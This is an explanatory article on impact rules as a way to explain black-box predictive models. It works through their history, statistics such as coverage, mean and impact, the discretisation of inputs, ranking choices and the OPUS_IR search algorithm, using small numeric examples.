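# Explaining a model's predictions with impact rules

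## What an impact rule says about a model

An impact rule links a condition on some inputs to the distribution of a numeric value. The left-hand side is a condition such as "temperature above 6", or several conditions joined by "and". The right-hand side gives the mean and a few other statistics of the numeric value over the records that meet the condition. Geoffrey Webb, a data-mining researcher, introduced the name in 2001 for a way of searching databases, for example to find the groups of customers that bring in the most profit. The numeric value can also be the output of a predictive model. The rules are then a form of explanation, because they identify the kinds of input for which the model returns unusually high or low numbers.

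People mostly want such explanations for black-box models, which they can study only by giving them inputs and recording the outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps the model's inner workings secret, but often they are available and simply too numerous to follow, like the weights of a neural network or a few thousand decision trees. For example, an engineer at an electricity company may want to know under what conditions a black-box model forecasts high consumption for a household the next day. An impact rule could give her a recognisable group, such as households whose mean consumption is above 14.74 kWh, along with the mean forecasts for that group and for all households. Feature-importance scores, a more familiar kind of explanation, would give her one number per input feature, with no threshold or group.

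### From association rules to impact rules

Impact rules developed from association rules, which *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) introduced for analyzing supermarket sales. Each record is one transaction, with a yes or a no for every item the store sells. A typical rule is that people who buy bread and butter also buy milk, where bread and butter form the antecedent and milk is the consequent. A rule's confidence is the share of transactions containing the antecedent that also contain the consequent, and its support is the share of all transactions that contain both. In an example from *Mining Quantitative Association Rules in Large Relational Tables* (Srikant and Agrawal, 1996), 30% of the transactions with beer also include diapers, and 2% of all transactions include both, so the confidence is 30% and the support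 is 2%. The analyst sets a minimum for each percentage, and the program returns every rule that meets both.

This scheme can't handle quantities, because an item is either in the basket or not, while an age or an income can take many values. Srikant and Agrawal addressed this by cutting each numeric column into ranges and treating each range as an item. In their example table of five people, everyone who is married and between 30 and 39 owns two cars, which gives a rule with 40% support and 100% confidence.

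The same five people show how the choice of ranges affects a rule. The only person without a car is unmarried, so the rule from "no car" to "unmarried" has a confidence of 100%. But it covers only one person in five, so its support is 20%, below the 40% minimum in this example. If the analyst puts zero cars and one car into a single range, the closest rule has a confidence of only 66.6%. Srikant and Agrawal call this a catch-22, because wider ranges raise support but can lower confidence. Their solution starts from narrow ranges and lets the program merge neighbouring ones, which takes longer to run and produces many near-duplicate rules.

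Splitting a numeric variable into ranges is easier to accept on the left-hand side of a rule than on the right. A condition has to be true or false, so a numeric input needs a threshold, and impact rules use thresholds there too. The target, on the right-hand side, is the numeric value the analyst wants to know about, and replacing it with a label such as "high" loses how high the value is.

Aumann and Lindell (1999), in *A Statistical Theory for Quantitative Association Rules*, therefore left the target undivided and described it by statistics such as its mean or variance. A rule in their form might be that women in a wage survey earn a mean of $7.90 an hour, compared with $9.02 for everybody. Keim and Wawryniuk describe this family of methods as a filter, in which the conditions select a subset of the database and the analysis then looks for significant differences between the numeric values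 in the subset and those in the full database. Without the overall mean of $9.02, a reader couldn't tell whether $7.90 is high or low. The abstract of the paper's journal version justifies statistical inference on the grounds that association rules are meant to find the extraordinary, and a subset is extraordinary only against some expectation. Variance is also useful because a group can have an ordinary mean but a much wider spread than the rest.

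Webb took up this proposal two years later in *Discovering Associations with Numeric Variables* (2001). In the abstract, which is reproduced on his web page *Impact Rules*, he argues that rules with a numeric target can uncover interactions that ordinary association rules with ranges cannot directly. He also presents new measures for deciding which rules are interesting, and faster algorithms for dense data, on which Aumann and Lindell's algorithm was infeasible. The search algorithm is called OPUS_IR. In a notice to data miners that August, *Impact rules segment data to optimize numeric outcomes* (2001), Webb offered free licences for a program called IREX and suggested using it to find the most and least profitable customers, those who cost the most to serve, or those who leave fastest.

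The name "impact rules" was meant to distinguish two kinds of rules that shared a name. Srikant and Agrawal used "quantitative association rules" for rules with ranges, and Aumann and Lindell later used the same term for rules with a mean on the right-hand side. In *Discovering Interesting Interrelationships with Undiscretized Quantitative Attributes in Large, Dense Databases* (2005), a master's thesis that Webb supervised, Huang calls the double use confusing and credits Webb with the name that ended it. But Webb's own page still gives "quantitative association rules" as another name for impact rules, so a reader who meets the older term has to check whether the right-hand side holds a range or a distribution.

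### The statistics of a rule

The following table of ten records illustrates the definitions. Huang and Webb (2005) invented it to demonstrate their method in *Discarding Insignificant Rules during Impact Rule Discovery in Large, Dense Databases*. They meant the target column as ordinary data, but here it represents the output of a black-box model, and the other three columns represent the model's inputs.

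| Record | cat1 | cat2 | num | target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 13 | 5.3 |
| 2 | B | D | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | B | C | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | A | C | 4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | A | C | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | A | C | 11 | 6.3 |
| 7 | B | C | 7 | 6.3 |
| 8 | B | D | 11 | 4.8 |
| 9 | B | D | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | A | C | 3 | 10 |

The features cat1 and cat2 are categorical. The feature num is numeric, and Huang and Webb split it into two ranges, 10 or below and above 10. Records 8 and 9 have identical inputs but different targets. This is common in real data, but a model without randomness returns the same output for the same input. To treat the targets as a model's outputs, we must therefore assume that the model has at least one further input that the table leaves out.

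The antecedent of an impact rule is a condition, or several conditions with "and" between them, and it covers a record if the record meets all of them. The coverage is the number of records that it covers. The sum is the total of the target over those records, and the mean is the sum divided by the coverage. Huang's thesis lists the variance, the minimum and the maximum as well, and then the statistic that shares its name with the rules. Impact, which Huang credits to Webb, is

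impact = (mean under the rule − mean over all records) × coverage.

The rule with the antecedent cat1 = A covers records 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10, whose targets are 5.3, 8.2, 6, 6.3 and 10.

| Statistic | cat1 = A | All records |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 35.8 | 51.9 |
| Mean | 7.16 | 5.19 |
| Variance | 3.67 | 8.60 |
| Minimum | 5.3 | 0 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Impact | 9.85 | 0 |

The model's outputs for the five inputs with cat1 = A average 7.16, which is 1.97 above the overall mean of 5.19. The impact is 5 × 1.97 = 9.85, which is how much more the five outputs add up to than five average outputs would. Even the lowest of the five outputs is above the overall mean, so the high average does not come from one or two extreme cases.

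Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter formula for the same quantity, sum − mean × coverage, where the mean is the overall mean. The calculation is then 35.8 − 5.19 × 5 = 9.85, as before. It is easy to use the rule's own mean by mistake, which gives 35.8 − 7.16 × 5 = 0. That mistake gives zero for every rule, because a rule's mean times the number of records it covers equals the sum.

Impact can be negative. The antecedent cat1 = B covers the other five records, with a sum of 16.1 and a mean of 3.22, so its impact is 16.1 − 25.95 = −9.85. This is the negative of the other rule's impact because the two rules together cover every record exactly once. When rules divide all the records without overlap, their sums add up to the grand total and their coverages add up to the number of records, so their impacts add up to zero.

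An antecedent with two conditions works in the same way. For example, "cat1 = A and num at 10 or below" covers only records 4 and 10. Their mean is 9.1, compared with 7.16 for cat1 = A alone, but the impact is 7.82, compared with 9.85, because fewer records contribute. Whether a high mean or a high impact is preferable depends on the analyst's question.

The literature uses "coverage" in two senses. Huang defines it as a count, but the minimum coverage of 0.3 that Huang and Webb set for this table is a proportion, or three records out of ten. Using the proportion in the formula would divide every impact by ten, so 9.85 would become 0.985, but the order of the rules would stay the same.

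The table also shows what is lost when the right-hand side of a rule is a range. Suppose an analyst labels every output above 5 "high". The association rule from cat1 = A to "high" then has a confidence of 100%. Adding the condition that num is 10 or below raises the mean output from 7.16 to 9.1, but the confidence stays at 100% and does not reflect the improvement. If the analyst moves the cut to 6, the confidence of the first rule drops to 60% because the outputs of 5.3 and 6 are no longer "high", even though the ten records and the model are the same. An impact rule has no such cut on its right-hand side, so its figures are the same in both cases.

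### When the target is a model's output

The arithmetic is the same wherever the target column came from, but the source determines what the rule is evidence of. In Webb's customer examples, each target value is a measured profit or cost, so a rule about those values is a claim about customers. Huang treats every database as a sample from a larger population and aims to learn about that population. If the target column holds a model's outputs, the rule is a claim about how the model responds to inputs, and that claim remains correct even where the model is badly wrong. Suppose the true values for the five records with cat1 = A average 4. The rule's mean is still 7.16, because it is the average of the model's outputs for those records. Someone auditing the model wants that number, but it would mislead someone who wants to know about households or customers.

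A finding about a model is easily mistaken for a finding about the world. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Algorithms for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compared several forecasting models and found that a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, did best. The study then applied LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black-box model's outputs around one input. Rainfall and wind speed were the dominant features, and the study reports them as key drivers of price fluctuations. But LIME explains the forecasting model, so its results support only the claim that the model's forecasts depend heavily on rainfall and wind speed. Weather may well affect electricity prices, but a nearest-neighbour model can also rely on rainfall because its values span a wide numeric range, unless the model's builders rescale the inputs. Good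 forecasts make it more plausible that weather drives prices but don't prove it, since a model can forecast well from a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. An impact rule could be misread in the same way.

A large advantage of a model over a database is that the analyst can make new records. No record in the table combines cat1 = A with cat2 = D. If the targets were measurements, the analyst would have to wait for such a case to occur to learn its target. With a model, she can submit the input and record the output. LIMREF, a method that explains single forecasts with impact rules, depends on such queries.

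Queries can also show whether the model uses the feature in a rule's antecedent, which the rule alone cannot establish. Apart from records 8 and 9, no two records in the table agree in both num and cat2, so a model that never receives cat1 could have produced exactly these outputs from num, cat2 and the input that the table omits. For such a model, the rule for cat1 = A would still have a mean of 7.16 and an impact of 9.85, because the records with an A happen to differ from the others in num, cat2 or the missing input. The analyst can test this by resubmitting record 1 with B in place of A and everything else unchanged, then switching the letter in the other nine records in the same way. If record 1 still gets 5.3 and the others also keep their outputs, cat1 does not affect the model's output on these inputs. The rule would still correctly describe which inputs get high outputs, but it would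 be wrong to tell a customer that her forecast is high because of the A.

When the analyst makes the records herself, every impact is relative to the mix of inputs she chooses, whereas the mix in a database at least reflects who the customers were. Suppose she adds a second copy of each of the three records with cat2 = D, so that the table has thirteen rows. The model and its output for each record stay the same, but the overall mean falls from 5.19 to 4.59, and the impact of cat1 = A rises from 9.85 to 12.84.

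## Preparing the inputs, outputs and conditions

Copying three rows of the ten-record table changed the impact of cat1 = A, although the model stayed the same. An analyst makes several such choices before searching for rules: which number to record as the model's output, which inputs to submit, and which conditions the rules may contain. The search program then ranks only the rules that these choices allow.

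### Which output to record

For a forecasting model, the obvious target is the forecast. Its unit does not affect the order of the rules, since switching from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours multiplies every impact by 1,000. Adding a constant to every output leaves the impacts unchanged. But a transformation such as a logarithm can reorder the rules, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

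The choice of output scale matters most for classifiers, which commonly return a probability p. The analyst can record p or convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.50 and has no upper or lower limit. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is larger than a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 in probability (0.10 against 0.04) but smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 1.65), because the odds go from 1 to 1.5 in the first case and from 19 to 99 in the second.

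Impact depends on averages of the output, so the same reversal can happen to rules. Suppose a fraud model scores card payments, and two rules cover two payments each.

| Antecedent | Model's probabilities | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount above $500 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| foreign card | 0.70, 0.999 | 0.850 | 3.88 |

When two rules have equal coverage, the one with the higher mean also has the higher impact, whatever the overall mean is. So the rule about the amount ranks first if the analyst records probabilities, but the rule about foreign cards ranks first if she records log-odds.

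Probability is usually the better choice when people act on the predicted number of cases. If a rule covers 200 payments whose mean predicted probability of fraud is 0.10 above the overall mean, its impact is 20, so the model predicts 20 more frauds among them than among 200 average payments. An impact in log-odds can't be read as a number of cases. Log-odds are better for studying how a model builds up its score. A logistic regression, for example, adds up the contributions of its inputs in log-odds, so a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere on that scale, but its effect on the probability shrinks near 0 and 1.

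Log-odds also give extreme outputs a lot of weight. If all the trees in a random forest agree, the model may return a probability of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. The analyst then has to cap the probability. A cap of 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9 and a cap of 0.999999 gives 13.8, so an arbitrary cap can determine which rule comes first.

Some other measures do not depend on the scale. *Distribution Rules with Numeric Attributes of Interest* (Jorge, Azevedo and Pereira, 2006) keeps the whole distribution of the target on the right-hand side of a rule. It compares this distribution with the overall one using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. That gap depends only on the order of the values, which is the same for probabilities and log-odds.

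An analyst who wants to know where a model fails can record its error. *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, can help with this because it looks for groups that differ from the whole dataset in a chosen metric. Recording both the signed and the absolute error shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall and how far off they are on average. For example, errors of +5 and −5 kWh average zero because the forecasts are not too high or too low overall, but the absolute errors average 5 kWh.

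Calculating errors requires true values, which rules out invented inputs. Using errors also changes what the rule describes, since erratic consumption alone can give a group of households large errors. A model's errors are often smaller on its training records than on new ones, so the analyst should use records that the model's builders kept out of training.

### Which inputs to submit

The most natural inputs are real records, ideally from the people or situations that the explanation is meant for. Another option is to build synthetic inputs by drawing each feature's value separately from the data. This keeps the distribution of each feature but discards the relations between features.

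Suppose a model forecasts 10 kWh for a small home without electric heating, and adds 6 kWh if the home is large and 2 kWh if it has electric heating. Among 100 real homes, half are large and half have electric heating, but large homes are more likely to have electric heating than small ones.

| Type of home | Forecast (kWh) | Real households | Expected in 100 separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, electric heating | 18 | 40 | 25 |
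| Large, other heating | 16 | 10 | 25 |
| Small, electric heating | 12 | 10 | 25 |
| Small, other heating | 10 | 40 | 25 |

The overall mean forecast is 14 kWh in both the real and the synthetic sample, and the condition "electric heating" covers 50 homes in each. But the mean forecast for these homes is 16.8 kWh in the real sample and 15 kWh in the synthetic one, so the condition's impact falls from 140 to 50. In the real sample, four out of five homes with electric heating are large, so their mean includes much of the effect of size. For "large and electric heating", the mean stays at 18 kWh, but the coverage drops from 40 homes to 25 and the impact from 160 to 100. The overall mean is the same in both samples only because the model adds the two effects. It would differ if electric heating raised the forecast more in large homes than in small ones.

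*Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's support as the probability that an input falls into it, and its deviation as the distance between the target's distribution in the group and overall. Both depend on the distribution of the inputs. The paper's theory uses regions called atoms, within which the target has the same distribution everywhere. The large homes with electric heating are an atom, since the model returns 18 for all of them. A different mix of inputs can't change the mean within an atom, but it can change the atom's coverage and the overall mean that the analyst compares the atom's mean with.

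Separate draws also produce combinations that never occur. With the ten-record table, they would pair cat1 = A with cat2 = D about 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3), although no record has both. Some combinations are impossible, such as a household whose lowest daily consumption is above its mean. The model still returns a number for them, but the training data may have had little influence on it. If that number is very high, a rule about impossible households can reach the top of the list. Such a rule describes the model correctly but is not useful to a customer.

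Real records are the better default for explaining how a model treats its current customers. Synthetic inputs are more useful for auditing rare cases. A compromise is to alter only a few features of real records, then discard any input that breaks a known constraint. If the question is about a single prediction, inputs close to the one behind that prediction are more relevant than the whole population. LIMREF uses a neighbourhood of this kind.

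### Turning features into conditions

A categorical feature needs little preparation, because each category becomes a condition, such as cat1 = A. The number of conditions can still grow quickly. Huang used census databases with 61 columns, and one database produced 1,889 conditions. It included an occupation column with more than 160 possible values. Merging related occupations reduces the number of conditions, and each merged condition covers more records.

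Numeric features need to be cut into intervals. Equal-width cuts make the intervals the same length, and equal-frequency cuts put about the same number of records in each. Target-aware cuts depend on where the outputs change. In the ten-record table, the column num has the values 3, 4, 7, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 15. Two equal-width intervals meet at 9, with three records below and seven above. Two equal-frequency intervals would have five records each, but three records share the value 11, so the closest splits are four and six or seven and three. Huang and Webb's cut at 10 gives the split into four and six.

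Taking the outputs into account gives a cut between 7 and 10. The condition "num at 7 or below" covers three records with a mean of 8.17, and its impact of 8.93 is the highest of any single cut on this column. The condition "num at 10 or below" also covers record 3, whose output is only 2, so the mean falls to 6.63 and the impact to 5.74. The equal-width cut at 9 happens to separate the same records as the best cut.

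Equal-width cuts work badly when a few values are extreme. One factory listed among the households can push all the real households into the lowest interval. Equal-frequency cuts avoid this, but they produce wide intervals where records are sparse, such as in very cold weather. Target-aware cuts can adapt to the model, but a cut that the analyst selects for its large difference will tend to show a smaller difference on new inputs.

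Jorge and colleagues used target-aware cuts on the left-hand side of their rules, chosen by a method that weighs the benefit of each extra cut against the complexity it adds. In a wage survey, one resulting condition is "age up to 25.5", which covers 17% of the people, with a mean wage of $6.12 an hour.

A badly placed cut can hide a threshold in the model. Suppose a model forecasts 30 kWh when the temperature is 0 °C or below and 10 kWh otherwise. The analyst submits twenty inputs, one for each whole degree from −1 to 18, and the overall mean is 12 kWh.

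| Condition | Coverage | Mean forecast (kWh) | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature at 0 or below | 2 | 30 | 36 |
| temperature at 3 or below | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| temperature at 8 or below | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Dividing the inputs into two equal groups puts the cut at 8. The resulting rule makes forecasts look slightly higher in cool weather, but eight of the ten forecasts it covers are the same as in warm weather. Dividing the inputs into four equal groups puts the lowest cut at 3, which is closer but still wrong. The minimum of 10 and maximum of 30 suggest that the rule mixes two kinds of input.

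The effect can even disappear. If the model returned 30 kWh only from 7 to 10 °C, a cut at 8 °C would leave two high forecasts on each side. Both rules would then have a mean of 14 kWh, equal to the overall mean, and an impact of zero, so temperature would appear not to matter.

With a black-box model, the analyst can look for the threshold by taking a real record, lowering the temperature one degree at a time, and noting where the forecast jumps. If the forecasts for many records jump at the same temperature, the cut belongs there. If the temperature at which they jump depends on the type of heating, no single cut suits every record, and the rule needs a second condition.

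### Cutting before or during the search

The most thorough comparison of these choices comes from subgroup discovery, a neighbouring field that searches for groups of records whose target values differ from the rest. In *For real*, Meeng and Knobbe (2020) ran 17,020 experiments on public datasets with either categorical or numeric targets. They varied when the program makes its cuts, whether it turns them into separate ranges or one-sided conditions, how many values it tries as cuts, and whether it keeps all the candidates for a feature or only the best one.

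One example of how timing affects the cuts uses the heights of thirteen people. Cuts at 170 and 179 cm divide the whole group roughly into thirds, but they put three of the six women in the lowest range, two in the middle and one in the highest. If a program makes new cuts after selecting the women, the new cuts fall at 169 and 171 cm, with two women in each range. Cuts made during the search can therefore become finer as the groups get smaller.

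The clearest result was that, for numeric targets, one-sided conditions such as "at most 179 cm" gave a better top group than separate ranges in 69 of 84 comparisons. Meeng and Knobbe scored groups by a z-score, which multiplies the difference in means by the square root of the group's size and divides by the overall standard deviation. The scores generally differed by 5–10%, and sometimes by as much as 40%. When a feature is cut into seven separate equal-frequency ranges, no condition on it can cover much more than a seventh of the records, whereas one-sided conditions can cover few records or many.

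Trying every value as a cut scored higher than trying only a few in 44 of 56 comparisons, but a few cuts reached more than 98% of the score on average. Keeping only the best candidate for each feature also lowered the score very little. The researchers found no universal rule for the number of ranges. For numeric targets with the z-score, the best number averaged seven or eight with one-sided conditions and four with separate ranges, but it varied a lot between datasets.

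The timing of the cuts had a less consistent effect. With one-sided conditions, a few cuts and all candidates kept, cutting during the search gave the better top group in 19 of 28 comparisons and the worse one in 5. With separate ranges, it gave the better group in 7 and the worse one in 15. The paper's general advice is to cut during the search, which had a stronger advantage on other scores, but the form of the conditions seems to matter more than the timing.

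These findings probably carry over to impact rules. Impact favours large groups more than any score Meeng and Knobbe tested for numeric targets, because it uses the full size of the group instead of its square root. But the strategies ranked in nearly the same order under all three of those scores, including one that ignores size, so the order may well hold for impact. However, their targets were measured values, not model predictions, and a model made of decision trees has sharp thresholds that could make exact cuts more valuable.

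The study also used only equal-frequency cuts, so it doesn't show whether target-aware cuts are better. Meeng and Knobbe cite an earlier comparison by Grosskreutz and Rüping, in which equal-frequency cuts did better overall on yes-or-no targets than target-aware cuts that minimize entropy, a measure of how mixed the target labels are.

Because OPUS_IR takes a fixed list of conditions, the analyst must cut continuous inputs into ranges before the search. Huang cut each one into three equal-frequency ranges, so no condition on such an input could cover much more than a third of the records. An analyst can instead give the same algorithm one-sided conditions. An input with seven ranges has six cuts and therefore twelve conditions, because each cut gives one condition for the values above it and one for the rest. The search then takes longer and returns more near-duplicate rules, such as rules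 that differ only in using "above 14" or "above 15", which a later step has to remove.

Some newer methods learn the cuts by gradient descent. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) uses it to adjust both ends of a range such as "18 < age < 32". An ordinary condition switches abruptly between false and true, so a tiny shift in its bound usually changes nothing and gradient descent has no slope to use. The method therefore uses soft conditions, whose values rise smoothly from 0 to 1 near the lower bound and fall again near the upper one. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) also trains soft rules by gradient descent, to find groups in which two populations differ. Neither approach would need access to a model's internals, because the gradient is computed for the rule and the model's outputs are already recorded. But gradient descent can miss the best rule,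 whereas OPUS_IR searches exhaustively over the conditions on its list.

Yang and colleagues use the target to choose their cuts before selecting any group. They fit a decision tree in which each leaf should contain records with a similar target distribution, then join leaves into a group of the required size. On 19 datasets with five minimum sizes each, this method found the most deviating group in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods. It led by so much partly because the other methods often returned no group that was large enough and so scored zero. This happened less often at the smallest minimum size, 50 records, where the tree-based method still came first on 14 of the 19 datasets. The experiment doesn't show how much the cuts alone helped, because the method can also join leaves with "or", which an impact rule cannot do.

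The analyst can also give the search several sets of cuts at once. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) cuts each numeric feature with several methods and combines the results into a hierarchy of wider and narrower ranges. People can also choose the cuts themselves. In *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026), human comparisons determine the relative widths of the ranges. Human judgement is useful for explanations because people can choose round numbers, and a customer will remember 15 kWh more easily than 14.74. The analyst can recompute the rule at the round number to see how much impact it loses.

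### Replacing raw inputs with summary features

Some models take inputs that make poor conditions. A forecasting model might receive a household's consumption for every half-hour of the past week, which is 336 numbers. A rule about the reading at 3:30 last Tuesday would be hard to use, and a single reading may hardly affect the forecast. The analyst can instead compute a few summary features, such as the mean, the trend and the highest daily total, and write conditions about those. LIMREF does this for single forecasts. A summary feature could also be the brightness of an image or the length of a text.

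Raw inputs that are already readable don't need to be replaced, and others may only need converting. For example, many models receive temperatures as standard deviations from the mean. The analyst can convert a threshold back into degrees without losing information, because each value on one scale matches exactly one on the other.

Many inputs can share the same summary value, such as a mean, and the model never receives that value. Suppose a model forecasts the next day's consumption by repeating the last day's. One household used 10 kWh a day for six days and 24 kWh on the seventh. Another used 24 kWh on the first day and 10 kWh on each of the other six. Both have a mean of 12 kWh, but the forecasts are 24 and 10 kWh. Across many households, those that use a lot on average tend to use a lot on the last day too, so a rule that links high mean consumption to high forecasts could still have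 a large impact even though the model doesn't calculate the mean.

Summary features also make the model harder to test. The analyst can change a raw feature such as cat1 by itself, but there are many ways to raise the second household's mean from 12 to 13 kWh. Adding 1 kWh to every day raises the forecast by 1, adding 7 kWh to the last day raises it by 7, and adding 7 kWh to the first day has no effect. The model also can't accept a mean or a trend as input, so an analyst who wants synthetic inputs has to generate complete consumption histories, submit those, and calculate the summaries afterwards.

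A wide spread of outputs under a rule can be a sign that the summaries leave out something the model uses. In this example, adding the last day's consumption as a feature would reveal what was missing, since every household with the same value would get the same forecast.

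## Ranking the rules and finding the best ones

Once the outputs are on record and the list of conditions is complete, the analyst has to decide what makes one rule better than another. A search program needs a single score for each rule, and the choice of score can change which rule comes first. These are five of the rules that the ten-record table allows:

| Antecedent | Coverage | Sum | Mean | Impact |
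|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat1 = A | 5 | 35.8 | 7.16 | 9.85 |
| cat1 = A and num at 10 or below | 2 | 18.2 | 9.10 | 7.82 |
| cat2 = C | 7 | 44.1 | 6.30 | 7.77 |
| num at 10 or below | 4 | 26.5 | 6.63 | 5.74 |
| num above 10 | 6 | 25.4 | 4.23 | −5.74 |

The rule "cat2 = C" has the highest sum, "cat1 = A and num at 10 or below" has the highest mean, and "cat1 = A" has the highest impact.

### Sum, mean or impact

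Ranking by sum mostly favors large groups. When all the outputs are positive, every extra record raises the sum, so "num above 10" gets a higher sum than "cat1 = A and num at 10 or below", even though the model's outputs for the first group are below average. The order also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every output would add 60 to the sum for "num above 10" but 20 to the sum for the smaller group, while their impacts would stay the same. Sums are useful if the total matters, for example if an electricity company wants to know which households account for most of its forecast load.

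The mean doesn't reflect how many records a rule covers, so the top rule often covers very few. If the list of conditions included "num at 3 or below", that rule would cover only record 10, and no other rule could beat its mean of 10. Analysts usually set a minimum coverage to avoid this, but the choice of minimum can change which rule ranks first. In the table above, "cat1 = A and num at 10 or below" has the highest mean if the minimum is two records. If the minimum is three, that rule is excluded and "cat1 = A" ranks first.

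A rule's impact is the sum of the differences between each covered record's output and the overall mean. An extra condition therefore raises the impact only if the records it removes have an average output below the overall mean. Adding cat1 = A to cat2 = C removes records 3 and 7, whose outputs total 2.08 less than twice the overall mean, so the impact rises from 7.77 to 9.85. Adding "num at 10 or below" to cat1 = A removes three records whose outputs total 2.03 more than three times the overall mean, so the impact falls to 7.82, even though the mean output of the covered records rises.

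Webb presented averages and totals as alternatives when publicizing impact rules. In his 2001 notice to data miners, he offered to find the groups with the highest or lowest "total or average value" of the target. Monash University's project description, *Extending association rule discovery to numeric data*, also mentions both average and aggregate measures, for outcomes such as health and profit.

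Ranking by a total can be useful because a small difference can matter a lot if it affects many records. Suppose the model's forecasts for 5,000 households with electric heating are 2 kWh above the overall mean, and its forecasts for 20 households with heated pools are 40 kWh above it. The impacts are 10,000 kWh and 800 kWh. Someone deciding how much electricity to buy needs to know about the heating first. An engineer looking for implausible forecasts would probably rather start with the pools, which ranking by the mean difference would put at the top.

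An analyst can rank rules by impact to learn what drives the model's outputs across a whole population, or by the mean to learn where the outputs are most extreme. Producing both lists is often worthwhile, since the second search needs no new outputs from the model. To find the lowest outputs instead of the highest, the analyst can reverse the sign of every output and run the same search.

One family of scores between the mean and impact multiplies the difference in means by the coverage raised to a power. A power of 0 gives the same order as the mean, and a power of 1 gives impact. A power of 0.5 gives the same order as the z-score that Meeng and Knobbe used in their experiments. For the two rules with cat1 = A, the order switches at a power of about 0.75, so the z-score still ranks the group of two records above the group of five.

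Multiplying by coverage doesn't protect the ranking against extreme outputs. Suppose the model forecasts 15 kWh for each of 1,000 households and 5,020 kWh for a factory that someone listed among them by mistake. The overall mean is 20 kWh, so the factory adds 5,000 to the impact of any rule that covers it, and each household subtracts only 5. A rule that covers the factory and 100 households has an impact of 4,500. No rule without the factory can have a positive impact, so the top rules would all be different ways of picking out the factory. The maximum output shown with each rule would reveal the problem, and the analyst should then remove the factory and search again.

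### Why not list every combination?

With n conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, because each condition is either in the antecedent or not. The six conditions in the ten-record table give 64, including the empty combination, which covers every record. Some are contradictory, such as "cat1 = A and cat1 = B". The number doubles with each new condition, so the 24 conditions that Huang and Webb derived from a small database about abalone give almost 17 million combinations.

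Limiting the length of the rules helps only up to a point. The census database has 1,889 conditions, and there are about 200 trillion ways to choose five of them, although many of those combine incompatible values from the same column.

The standard way to reduce this number came from association rules. *Efficient search for association rules* (Webb, 2000) describes the best-known algorithm, Apriori, as a two-stage process. The first stage finds the frequent itemsets, which are the combinations of conditions that occur more often than a chosen minimum. Adding a condition can never increase the number of records covered, so if a combination is too rare, the program can ignore every larger combination that contains it. The second stage makes rules from the frequent itemsets, using stored counts of how often each one occurs instead of going back to the database each time.

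Finding all frequent itemsets works well for supermarket baskets, since few sets of products are often bought together, but badly for dense data, where many conditions are true of many records. Webb gives the example of adding facts about customers to their baskets. A fact that is true of half the customers will occur frequently with many combinations of products, and a few such facts can make the number of frequent itemsets unmanageable. With its standard settings, Apriori found 14,567,892 frequent itemsets in a forest cover database with only 120 items.

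The inputs of a predictive model are usually dense. Every household, for example, has a mean consumption, a temperature and a type of heating, so each record satisfies one condition for every feature.

The stored frequencies are enough to calculate the confidence of an association rule, but not the mean of a numeric target. Huang points out that Aumann and Lindell's method, which searches using frequent itemsets, therefore has to go through the data many more times to collect the rules' statistics.

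The minimum frequency is also hard to choose. Huang notes that the workable range is often narrow, with an unmanageable number of rules below it, and that a strong pattern in a small group can fall under the minimum. Her example is vodka and caviar, which few people buy but which sell together and are more profitable than bread and milk. A minimum that keeps the rule for bread and milk may remove the one for vodka and caviar.

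In a k-optimal search, the analyst instead says how many rules she wants and which measure to rank them by. The program returns the k highest-scoring rules that meet any other constraints she sets. She can still set a minimum coverage, and Huang and Webb used 1% in their experiments, but she no longer needs it to limit the number of rules. Choosing k also saves work, because the program can discard any rule that can't enter the best k, even if it covers many records. Apriori can't do this in its first stage, because it considers each itemset by itself before it has any rules to compare.

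### How OPUS_IR searches

OPUS stands for "optimized pruning for unordered search". The search is unordered because "cat1 = A and cat2 = C" is the same antecedent as "cat2 = C and cat1 = A", so examining both would waste time. OPUS_IR applies OPUS to impact rules in a single stage and holds all the data in memory.

Before the search starts, the program lists the records that satisfy each condition. In the ten-record table, the list for cat1 = A contains records 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the list for "num at 10 or below" contains records 3, 4, 7 and 10. To find the records that satisfy both conditions, the program takes those that appear in both lists, which are 4 and 10. It then looks up their stored outputs, so testing another million antecedents doesn't require any more queries to the black-box model.

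The basic pseudocode in Huang's thesis is a procedure that repeatedly calls itself. Its two inputs are the current antecedent, which is empty at first, and the available conditions, which at first are all the conditions. Each call also starts an empty list named SoFar. The procedure then does the following:

1. Take the next available condition and add it to the current antecedent.
2. Check whether the new antecedent, alone or with any of the other available conditions, could still give a wanted rule. If it couldn't, go back to step 1.
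3. Calculate the statistics of the target for the new antecedent and record the rule.
4. Run the whole procedure again, with the new antecedent as the current one and the contents of SoFar as the available conditions.
5. Add the condition to SoFar and go back to step 1.

With four conditions a, b, c and d, the program first examines a alone, because SoFar is still empty. Next it examines b, then b with a. Then it examines c and combines it with a, with b, and with both. Finally it examines d and combines it with everything before it. If the program skips nothing, each of the 15 combinations comes up exactly once. The search is depth-first, so the program finishes all the combinations under c before it starts on d. It stores only its current path and the best rules so far, so it uses much less memory than a method that stores every frequent itemset.

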